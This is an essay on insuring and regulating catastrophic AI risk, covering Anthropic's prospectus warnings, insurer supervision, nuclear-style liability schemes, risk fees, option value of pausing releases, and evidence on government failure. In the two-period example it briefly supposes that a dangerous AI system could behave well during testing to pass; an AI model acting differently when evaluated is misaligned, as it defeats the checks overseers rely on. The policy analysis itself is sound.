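In October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that there may be no single insurer with enough capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic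 or existential risks to humanity".

Companies fill prospectuses with warnings, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't told of a risk, so Anthropic's warning is weaker evidence than an insurer's refusal would be. But it fits what Allen reports about the limits on cover, and Anthropic had already reached those limits. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that the company's insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

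Anthropic can pay for some large harms itself. Mowshowitz (2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which would cover a $20 billion harm several times over but only 13% of a $1 trillion one. He also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, so much less than $131 billion might be left for victims. In late November, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. Such checks could partly replace an insurer's inspections.

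The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey do not expect the shortage to last. They argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a specialised market to grow as it had for cyberattacks. They may well be right about chatbot errors and faulty hiring software. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Insurers built that market by collecting claims data, and such data would not give them the capital to cover a $1 trillion loss.

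Unlike the advocates, Allen fears that businesses unable to insure their use of AI will avoid it, which would amount to harsh regulation that nobody voted for. A hospital or a bank, for example, might avoid AI because it would bear much of any loss itself. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. A shortage of insurance could therefore make AI's customers too cautious while leaving its developers not cautious enough.

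### Insurers as inspectors

The usual proposal is to make developers buy insurance and let the insurers supervise them. LawAI, a research institute, argues that insurers might do this well because preventing accidents lets them cut premiums and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, they gain directly from every claim they prevent. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and devices that monitor driving, and they paid for the American institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

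But insurance also weakens the customer's own reason to be careful. Trout asks whether the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect. Suppose an uninsured developer runs a 1% risk of disaster, and with insurance but no supervision it takes less care, so the risk rises to 1.2%. Insurance makes the public safer if the insurer's inspections then cut the risk to 0.6%, but less safe if they cut it only to 1.1%, which is still above the original 1%.

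He concludes that insurance can help most where other pressures are weak. A company whose product injures its customers will lose sales, so insurance adds little. A disaster that harms strangers reduces sales much less, and overconfident founders racing for market share are likely to underestimate the risk of one.

Trout therefore recommends that the law require a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, since a subsidiary with only its parent's money adds nothing to what victims can collect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems, but he states that the company did not fund the research.

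Trout wants a single insurer because competing insurers have trouble supervising the companies they insure. If one insurer pays for safety research, its rivals can use the results, and if it makes strict demands, its customers can leave. His evidence comes mainly from nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how American nuclear insurers pool their capital and send specialist engineers to inspect plants. A mutual owned by the power companies also requires its members to join an industry body that carries out its own inspections. In one case, a company ignored warnings, so the industry body took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

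Cyber insurance has a much worse record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied it in 2025 for lessons about AI, and Allen summarises their findings. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed customers for ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

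Trout's single insurer would remove the competition that caused some of this. But he also argues that insurers may supervise developers better than public agencies can, partly because agencies are "not disciplined by the market or a profit motive". A monopoly whose customers must buy from it by law faces little market discipline either. He suggests regulating its premiums or making it a mutual. A public agency would have to regulate the premiums, and the owners of a mutual would be the companies it was supposed to restrain. They would all want to prevent a disaster that ruined them all, but they would also want to keep premiums low and new rivals out.

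If a company is not allowed to operate without insurance, an insurer that can refuse to cover it is in effect a licensing agency. The insurer might be better at this than an agency created by a legislature, because it would lose its own money if it were lax. But a critic who opposes licensing because the licensor may be ignorant or captured would still have to ask whether the insurer may be ignorant or captured too.

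The insurer's stake also depends on how much it covers. In the running example, a $1 billion precaution halves a 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm. If the insurer covers the first $200 billion, the precaution saves it an average of $1 billion in claims. That equals the precaution's cost, so the insurer and developer together would just break even. An insurer that covers only $20 billion saves an average of $100 million and would have no financial reason to insist on the precaution. Trout thinks that raising the limit far above $200 billion would produce little extra care, but offers no measurements to support this.

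Allen draws a different lesson from cyber insurance. He thinks it failed because insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, and he wants governments to license independent organisations to inspect companies' systems. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such organisations to take part in a voluntary trial from July 2027. A company whose system passed could use the result as evidence if someone sued it. The idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that also paid for Allen's paper.

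Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio forbid verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but verifiers would still want developers to hire them again. Allen's answer would be stronger if the insurer or the state chose the verifier.

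### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover nuclear power at any price that electricity companies could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. Each operator now carries private insurance, the whole industry contributes if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the federal government backs both. The law also caps liability and directs claims to the plant's operator, regardless of who is at fault.

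Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is among the advocates of a similar scheme for AI, and wants compulsory liability insurance on the nuclear model. An industry report that Allen discusses sketches a first layer of about $500 million and a second in the low tens of billions.

With those figures, the scheme could leave a developer with less to fear from a disaster than it has now. Suppose the two layers together came to $30 billion and the government paid for everything above that. The entire industry would then pay 3% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. A developer with $131 billion could lose all of it without the scheme, but at most $30 billion with it. Trout avoids this problem in principle, because he wants the cap to be well above what a developer could pay. For the richest companies, such a cap would be far above the amount insurers are likely to cover.

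Allen proposes to prepare the federal layer in stages and argues that if private insurance develops well, the guarantee "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". But even a guarantee that never pays out can create moral hazard for taxpayers, as insurance does for insurers. If developers take more risks because taxpayers stand behind them, the public bears the added risk even in years when nothing goes wrong.

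Demsetz's argument also applies to the decision to create the scheme. Congress took the insurers' refusal as a reason to help, but the refusal might have meant that nuclear power was not worth its risks. It was equally possible that the technology was worth having and the insurers lacked the capital or information to cover it. Legislators could not tell from the refusal alone which explanation was right, so they had to use their own judgment.

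The United States has roughly a hundred commercial nuclear reactors at known addresses, all overseen by one federal agency, whereas a fault in an AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses at once. Allen thinks the law would therefore need to define in advance which failures count and who certifies them. Insurers spent years disputing $1.4 billion in claims from a 2017 cyberattack, citing a policy exclusion for acts of war. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so deciding who has to contribute would be fairly easy.

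### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout has also proposed that the state insure developers directly against losses too large for private insurers to cover. He argues that governments already do this without charging for it, because after a major disaster they can hardly refuse to help the victims or rescue a vital industry, and everybody knows this beforehand. The real choice is therefore between a free, unspoken guarantee and one that developers pay for.

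Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each large training run. For the developer with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $10 billion. Taking the $1 billion precaution would cut the fee to $5 billion, so the developer would take it. The fee would work the same way if the danger were extinction, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying out afterwards. Trout acknowledges that it is a tax on risk.

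To estimate the risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts put the risk above 1%, and the group had predicted only 20%, that answer earns a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so each expert should earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too.

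Developers would want to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee, surveying many more independent experts than developers, and fining anyone who colludes. These are sensible precautions, but the method only rewards people for answering honestly. If most of the experts share the same mistake, their honest answers will still be wrong, and if the disaster is rare, people may not discover the mistake until it happens.

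Trout criticises nuclear indemnity fees because the government calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, which gave the operator no reason to run the plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. He also refers to individual fees for each developer. If these fees did not reflect each developer's precautions, they would have the same flaw as the nuclear fees, and a developer could lower its fee only by training a smaller model.

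(He would use the money to support safety research, with a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. In its standard form, a $4 million gift from one developer attracts no public money, while $1 million from each of four developers attracts another $12 million.)

A libertarian might prefer that whoever creates the risk pay the people at risk instead of the state, because nobody may risk other people's lives and property without paying them, just as nobody may steal from them. People already tolerate small risks from others, such as aeroplanes flying over their houses, and a small payment could be enough to make such a risk acceptable. If the danger is that everyone dies, the payment has to be made in advance, since nobody would be alive to receive it afterwards.

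Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each person would accept $1,000 to bear that risk. The developer would owe $8 trillion, so it would have to stop or find a safer method. If it cut the risk to 0.001%, it would owe each person $10 at the same rate, or $80 billion in total. The rule has no requirements for models or computing power, so the developer decides how to reduce the danger.

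But people would name different prices. Someone with a fortune to enjoy would probably ask for more than someone poor, and some people would refuse any sum. If everyone has to agree, a single refusal stops the project. If an official sets the price, some people will have to accept a risk they never agreed to, and the scheme is no longer the voluntary trade that attracted libertarians.

A developer could instead offer to pay in future profits, promising humanity an extra 1% of whatever a superintelligent system eventually produces. That promise could nominally be worth more than any fee, but it would cost the developer nothing today and would not make the system safer. Yet insisting on cash could block a project that many people might gladly accept, such as one with a tiny chance of disaster and a very good chance of curing most diseases.

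Critics of regulation object most to the discretion this charge would give officials. Unlike damages, it would be based on somebody's opinion about a harm that has not happened. An official with the power to set the charge could make almost any unpopular activity too expensive to continue by calling it dangerous. Supporters can answer that the law already allows people to stop a punch before it lands. But a raised fist is much better evidence than a disputed forecast, so courts would need a way to test the forecast before anyone had to pay.

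Charging nothing sets the price at zero, which is correct only if the risk is negligible. Suppose the right charge is $80 billion and the official is wrong by a factor of ten. A charge of $8 billion would still give the developer more reason to take care than it has now, but a charge of $800 billion could end a project that the people at risk would have accepted.

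## Harms that cannot be undone

Much of the case for markets is that they correct mistakes. A company that launches a bad product loses customers and its rivals learn what to avoid, so nobody has to know beforehand which products will fail. But people have to survive a mistake to learn from it, and they can't try again if an AI system kills everyone or does irreparable damage.

Liability has the same weakness. Except when they award damages for near misses, courts act only after a system has done harm, and they rely on the threat of future lawsuits to change how developers behave.

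Some ordinary business decisions also can't be undone. A developer that runs its model as an online service can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but one that publishes a model for anyone to download can't retrieve the copies. Publishing may still be the right decision, though a developer that waits can still publish later.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow, whose paper on invention Demsetz had attacked, later worked on this idea with Anthony Fisher. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered wild land that somebody wants to develop. Nobody can undo the development, and people will know more later about what the wild land was worth. Arrow and Fisher found that a planner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving will develop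 too much, because the comparison ignores the chance to use what people learn later. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

Suppose a dam in a canyon would be worth 100. The untouched canyon is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 180, so it is worth 90 on average, and building the dam looks better. But if scientists will know the canyon's value in ten years, a planner who waits can build the dam if the canyon is worth 0 and keep the canyon if it is worth 180. Waiting is then worth 140 on average. Even if the delay loses electricity worth 10, waiting is better than building now by 30. If somebody could later restore the canyon for free, there would be no reason to wait.

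The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposed that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should accept some burden now to keep the option of preventing it later, for example by taking some precautions before the evidence is complete. He proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. Irreversible harms and catastrophes do not always coincide. A country can recover from a catastrophic war, and the extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent but probably not a catastrophe.

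Every loss is permanent in one sense, because nobody can go back in time. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two more useful ideas in mind. The first is the loss of flexibility. Keeping flexibility has what economists call option value, which can justify spending extra on precautions. The second is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, and he sees this second idea as a way of thinking about the loss rather than a case for any particular policy.

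Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. But option value doesn't show that any particular delay is worthwhile, because that depends on how much people would learn during the delay and whether they could act on what they learned.

### The critics' case for waiting

Critics of regulation also cite option value as a reason to delay new rules. For example, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends "strategic forbearance" in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, its response to a September 2025 request from the White House science office. Under this approach, the government would enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, collect evidence about AI, and write new rules when it knows more.

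The argument depends on bad rules being hard to remove. ICLE quotes the legal scholars Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who point out that if Amazon Prime had been a bad idea, customers would have ignored it and competitors would have gained. No competitor can drive out a bad regulation. In support, ICLE cites Arrow and Fisher, whose paper concerned land, and extends their reasoning to regulation. If adopting a rule is the irreversible step, it makes sense to learn more before taking it.

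This is a fair use of the idea, but it means that both sides recommend waiting, with ICLE asking the government to wait while companies keep releasing AI systems and many advocates asking the companies to wait. Option value favours neither policy until somebody has compared how hard the releases and the rules would be to reverse, and ICLE examines only the rules. Courts and agencies can deal with most of the harms it discusses, such as deceptive advertising and biased hiring software, after they occur. It also cites Sunstein on the difficulty of regulating under uncertainty, but not his argument that uncertainty can justify early precautions when a harm may be permanent.

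Two of the paper's recommendations also fit poorly with its reasoning. It recommends an expiry date or compulsory review for every new AI rule. If these worked, rules would be easier to undo and there would be less reason to delay them. It also recommends that Congress stop states from regulating how companies design and train AI models, and offers as a template the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which has restricted the states for nearly half a century. By the same reasoning, a ban that might last as long should also wait until more is known, especially since it would prevent anyone from learning from the states' experiments.

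### The space-launch precedent

ICLE's main example of successful forbearance is the law on private human spaceflight, the US Congress' *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* (2004). The act limited the government's power to make safety rules for the people on board. For eight years, the regulator could restrict a design feature or operating practice for their sake only if it had already seriously injured or killed someone on a commercial flight, or had contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. (ICLE gives the end of the restriction as 2023, because Congress kept extending it. Temporary forbearance can outlast its schedule too.)

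In exchange, passengers had to give written consent. The company had to tell them about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and warn them that the government had not certified the vehicle as safe.

But the act treated everyone else differently. The regulator kept its full powers to protect public health, public safety and property, and nobody could launch a person into space without a licence or permit. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* follows the same division. It aims to provide "an acceptable level of safety" for the general public, but only to make sure that those on board know the risks.

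The safety record under this arrangement was good. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), no accident on a commercial human spaceflight mission had killed a passenger or a member of the public. A 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another. ICLE also credits the act with helping to produce reusable rockets and lunar landers, but this is less convincing, because an uncrewed lunar lander gains nothing from a delay in passenger safety rules.

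The act suits dangers that become apparent through small accidents. A crash that kills one of two pilots is terrible, but investigators can study it, the company can change the design, and the regulator gains the power to intervene. The people most at risk also knew about the danger and accepted it. Waiting for the first serious injury would make much less sense if the first accident could destroy a city.

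The same division applied to AI would let a company try an unreliable system on its own accounts, or let a patient join a trial of an AI doctor after hearing the risks. It would not let a developer release a system that might help a stranger make a pathogen, because the people who would die have not consented to the risk. For such harms, the precedent supports giving a regulator power over the release beforehand. ICLE itself stresses that the aviation regulator kept its authority to license launches, but it does not propose an equivalent for AI.

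The precedent doesn't show that such a regulator would work well. An aviation official can estimate where the pieces of a rocket would fall and keep people out of the area. Nobody can make a similar estimate of where a general-purpose AI model would cause harm, so an AI official with the same legal powers would know much less when using them.

### A two-period example

The following figures are invented. An AI system would produce benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it in either period causes a permanent loss of 150.

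Releasing the system now brings benefits of 20 and an expected loss of 15, so it is worth 5. Alternatively, the government could pause the release for one period while researchers find out whether the system is safe. There is a 90% chance that it is safe, in which case people get benefits of 10 in the second period. If it is dangerous, nobody releases it. Waiting is therefore worth 9. It gives up 11 in expected benefits to avoid an expected loss of 15.

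The pause may never end. The agency might keep renewing it out of excessive caution, or because the developer's rivals lobby for renewal. If r is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, waiting is worth 9(1 − r), which is more than 5 only if r is below 4/9, or about 44%.

Waiting also helps only if people learn something from it. If they learn nothing during the pause, the chance of danger is still 10%, but only one period of benefits remains. Releasing the system would then bring benefits of 10 and an expected loss of 15, so the best choice is not to release it. Waiting is therefore worth 0, which is worse than releasing the system at the start.

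Most tests catch only some dangerous systems. Suppose a test passes every safe system and catches a fraction q of dangerous ones. A dangerous system that passes produces a benefit of 10 and a loss of 150. Since there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, waiting is worth 9 − 14(1 − q) if people release whatever passes. Waiting is the better choice only if the test catches more than about 71% of dangerous systems, which may be difficult if a dangerous system can behave well during the test.

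The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, and the pause always ends | 5 | 9 |
| 30% chance that the pause becomes permanent | 5 | 6.3 |
| 50% chance that the pause becomes permanent | 5 | 4.5 |
| Test catches 70% of dangerous systems | 5 | 4.8 |
| Pause teaches nothing | 5 | 0 |
| 5% chance that the system is dangerous | 12.5 | 9.5 |

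In the last row, releasing the system now is better even though the test is perfect and the pause is certain to end. Releasing and pausing are equally good when the chance of danger is about 7%. People like Salib can therefore use the same method as people like Ball and Rozenshtein and reach the opposite conclusion, since the two groups disagree mostly about the size of the danger.

Waiting looks worse with only two periods because the pause takes up half of the future. With 20 periods and a loss of 1,500 (the same multiple of the total benefits as before), releasing now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 171, so waiting is better unless the chance of a permanent pause is above about 71%. When the pause is short compared with the time people could enjoy the benefits, the risk of it becoming permanent must be much greater than in the two-period case to make waiting the worse choice.

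Critics can also argue that people learn about a new technology mainly by using it, so a pause would teach them little. This is a good objection to stopping all use, but a small trial might teach enough. Suppose a trial with a tenth of the users brings a benefit of 1, carries an expected loss of 1.5, and reveals whether the system is safe. The trial and what follows it are worth 8.5 together, nearly as much as waiting with a perfect test. ICLE favours pilot programmes for roughly this reason. But a small trial keeps the expected loss this low only if the harm grows with the number of users. If one user is enough to start a pandemic, a small trial could carry most of the danger of a full release.

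The example also assumes that nobody else releases a similar system during the pause. If a foreign rival does, people may suffer the loss anyway, and the pause has only deprived them of the benefits.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a way to preserve both kinds of option. Winter and Bullock agree with ICLE that governments find it hard to change course once they have adopted a form of regulation. But they point out that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

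They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate. Their proposals include reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, and "if-then" rules that take effect only when a specified event happens. They think the burden on companies would be small. For instance, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

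In the two-period example, better testing would raise q, and an agency that could recognise a safe system would have less reason to prolong a pause. Flexible rules would also be easier to correct. SB 1047 fixed its threshold at $100 million in training costs. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, but an agency with power over the definition could have changed it faster.

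Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on this preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. This reasoning addresses the risk of wasting money better than the risk of misusing power, since an agency that can act quickly against dangerous models can also do so against harmless ones. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the worry about unaccountable officials and suggest narrow powers and political oversight, but narrow powers leave the agency less able to deal with a danger nobody foresaw.

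They also discuss the argument that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They accept this in theory but doubt that it settles what to do about AI, because the benefits might be infinite too. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could be the fatal mistake. They add that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Those deaths are permanent, but survivors can still change the rules and prevent more.

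### Fear of catastrophe and lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan describes a far worse kind of permanent government failure, a totalitarian state that never falls. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, he concludes that totalitarian regimes were short-lived largely by luck, not by nature. Hitler lost power only because he lost a war, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died.

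The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because of the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had, Deng allowed markets, and Gorbachev began reforms that got out of control. Caplan argues that the lack of food and freedom did not force these changes, since both regimes were most secure when they were starving millions. The new leaders had lost faith in the system, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea did, but it would then fall behind its rivals until one of them could overthrow it.

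If a world government became totalitarian, its officials would have no freer country to envy and no rival to keep up with. Technology could also remove the threat from reformers. Caplan thinks better surveillance would add little, because the threat comes from secret doubters inside the ruling party. But brain scans might expose those doubters, and longer lifespans might let the same dictator rule for centuries.

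In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could give people a reason to create a world government, and that uniting against a threat might be more dangerous than the threat itself.

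His comparison depends on how likely the other disasters are. The book covered AI among other dangers, but only nuclear war made him hesitate. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% can accept his 5% estimate and still think AI is the greater danger.

Readers of an earlier post on Econlib (2005) disagreed about whether a world government would turn out this way. One thought that a carefully written constitution could prevent it and that a would-be dictator would lack the usual excuse of a foreign enemy. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if nobody could leave.

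Extinction cannot be reversed, while even a terrible government leaves people alive who might replace it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that war, resistance and failed successions have typically brought such states down. A world state would have no foreign enemies, but it would still face resistance and failed successions. If it had a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%, which Caplan's technologies might make possible. Extinction is not necessarily the outcome to fear more just because it is harder to reverse, since some people would think a thousand years of terror worse.

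Ordinary bad rules are much less permanent than either. Federal officials controlled American airline fares and routes for four decades. Travellers never got back what they had overpaid, but Congress voted in 1978 to end the controls.

Caplan's warning therefore applies to some AI proposals much more than others. A state law that makes developers publish safety plans does almost nothing to make a world government more likely. A worldwide ban on training large models, enforced by inspectors who could enter any data centre, would do more. Suppose such a ban cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1% but raised the chance of lasting tyranny from 0.5% to 1%. Ignoring its other drawbacks, the ban would be worth having unless the tyranny were more than twice as bad as extinction.

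## How governments have handled catastrophic and AI risks

A totalitarian world government is an extreme case. A government is much more likely to mishandle AI in familiar ways, such as when its officials don't understand the technology or end up protecting the companies they oversee. By Demsetz's rule, people who want the state to act have to estimate how much such faults would matter. The evidence for that estimate comes from how governments have handled other dangers and, so far, AI.

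### Ways a government could fail

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that US agencies had carried out the AI tasks required by one law and two executive orders, such as listing the AI systems they used. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements, though some agencies may have complied without publishing anything. Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous is far harder than listing one's own software, and most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

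Governments can also be slow to act and slow to end policies that are no longer needed. The economist Clifford Winston (2006), in *Government Failure versus Market Failure*, describes American farm price supports as essentially programmes from the 1930s that outlived their purpose. He adds that when antitrust officials spend years on a monopoly case, the market has often changed by the time they finish. An AI rule that took as long to write might apply to models that were no longer in use.

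Politicians gain little by preventing disasters that would happen after they leave office, and voters seem to weaken the incentive further. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared US presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saves about $15 in later damage. Voters may reward preparation for an AI catastrophe even less, because they have never seen one.

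Established firms can benefit from rules that keep competitors out. Winston cites research on dentists by Kleiner and Kudrle, who found that patients paid more in states with stricter licensing, but their teeth were no healthier and they brought no fewer malpractice suits. Requiring a licence to develop AI could have a similar effect. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that certification and continuous audits have high fixed costs, which make it harder for new firms to enter.

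Rivalry can lead states to break agreements they have signed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat until the country collapsed. States have cooperated well on other dangers. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. But industry found substitutes for those chemicals, and states did not expect them to provide a military advantage. Powerful AI is more like biological weapons in this respect. The risk-analysis firm RANE warns in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that American limits on releasing models could let Chinese competitors win.

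The state may also create the danger itself, as it did at Sverdlovsk. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years so that the agency could break into computers. Somebody stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers used it in the 2017 cyberattack that led to the $1.4 billion insurance dispute. A government that wants AI for its own spies and soldiers has mixed motives when it regulates the companies that supply it.

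Finally, as Trout pointed out, neither a government nor an insurer can compensate anybody for extinction. The case for state action against extinction therefore has to rest entirely on preventing it. Officials also have little at stake personally. American law generally bars people from suing the federal government over its policy judgements, so an official who wrongly approved a dangerous model would probably lose less than the developer who built it. Shavell's reasoning about firms that can't pay for the harm they cause therefore applies to officials too.

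### Winston's review of American policy

Stories of both government failure and market failure are easy to collect. Winston tried to be more systematic by gathering published research on US policies meant to correct market failures, from antitrust law to pollution control, and comparing the policies' benefits with their costs. He mostly left out the government's studies of its own policies because independent scholars had not checked them. He concluded that government failure costs the United States hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and may cost considerably more than market failure.

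Some of his examples concern health and safety. The Superfund programme, which cleans up hazardous waste sites, spent 95% of its money on projects that removed only 0.5% of the sites' cancer risk. The median cost per life saved was $388 million. The federal mine safety agency imposed costs more than twice as large as its benefits.

But much of the waste he measures has little to do with danger. The yearly losses he quantifies in his summary total $66 billion to $82 billion, mostly from badly priced roads, airports and public transport. The rest comes from tariffs and farm supports, where he sees no serious market failure to correct. By contrast, he calls pollution and other externalities "serious social problems justifying government intervention", but finds that policy has often reduced them at too high a cost.

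That verdict depends on how he defines failure. Winston counts a policy as a government failure if another policy could have done substantially better, even when the first did more good than harm. Suppose a rule costs 60 and brings benefits of 100, while an ideal tax would bring the same benefits at a cost of 30. The rule is a failure by his definition because it wastes 30, but it is still 40 better than doing nothing. The tax is a fair standard only if a real legislature would pass it. Sometimes a better policy was clearly attainable. When the government let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, they cut pollution for 25% to 34% less than conventional rules would have cost. But Congress never adopted the emissions tax on all vehicles that Winston recommended for car exhaust, so there he is comparing a real policy with an ideal one.

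His evidence is also weakest on the benefits of preventing harm, which matter most for catastrophes. He allows that drug regulation may save lives by discouraging companies from making harmful drugs, and that antitrust law may discourage collusion, but nobody had measured either effect. A policy against rare disasters would do nearly all its good by preventing them.

Winston has since put more trust in markets. In a 2025 book, quoted in Econbrowser's *Clifford Winston* (2025), he argues that failed policies are "rarely reformed in the long run", whereas a market that fails at first may correct itself. For example, a new company with better technology may undercut a monopolist whom the government failed to restrain. This argument is reasonable for monopolies, but not for harms that cannot be undone. In a book review published by the Cato Institute that year, Winston also acknowledged that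 there is little causal evidence on why governments choose inefficient policies and keep them. This makes it hard to predict from his list how a new kind of agency would perform.

### Moss's answer

David Moss, a historian of regulation, replies to research of this kind in *Reversing the Null*, though he does not name Winston. He imagines medical researchers who study only accidents, negligence and fraud. Their studies could all be accurate and still leave readers with the false impression that nobody should go to a doctor. Moss wants scholars to start by assuming that government always fails, then look for exceptions and work out what they have in common.

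He makes an exception for banking. The United States had nine major financial panics between 1792 and 1933. Congress then imposed strict rules and deposit insurance on commercial banks, with lighter rules for the rest of finance, and about fifty years passed without another serious crisis.

The medical analogy is a little unfair to Winston, who reported the successes he came across but found few. Fifty calm years in one country also cannot prove that the rules kept it calm, since much else changed after 1933. The way the calm ended supports the critics' complaint that governments are slow. Bear Stearns, an investment bank outside the strict rules, grew from about $35 billion in assets in 1990 to nearly $400 billion in early 2007. In 2004 regulators let the largest investment banks opt into voluntary supervision, but they did not update the rules when the danger moved to a different part of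 the industry. Moss blames a general hostility to regulation, which he thinks research on government failure encouraged. Even if he is right, real officials would have to work amid the same hostility.

### Air pollution

Clean air is probably the best example of successful regulation. *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020*, a 2011 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), projected that the law's 1990 amendments would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The EPA's summary, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act*, puts the benefits for that year at almost $2 trillion and the direct costs at $65 billion.

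An agency that evaluates its own programme has a reason to judge it favourably, which is why Winston avoids such studies. But independent economists also find large net benefits. *50 years in, the Clean Air Act's societal benefits still outweigh costs* (2020) reports an estimate by the Berkeley economists Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker that benefits exceed costs by ten to one. In the most polluted areas, a company building a new plant must pay another company to cut its emissions. Shapiro and Walker used the prices of these deals to estimate the cost of a further cut in pollution, then compared it with the value of the cut. Their result suggests that the rules were too lenient. Currie and Walker (2019), in *What Do Economists Have to Say about the Clean Air Act*, attribute much of the improvement in American air quality to the act.

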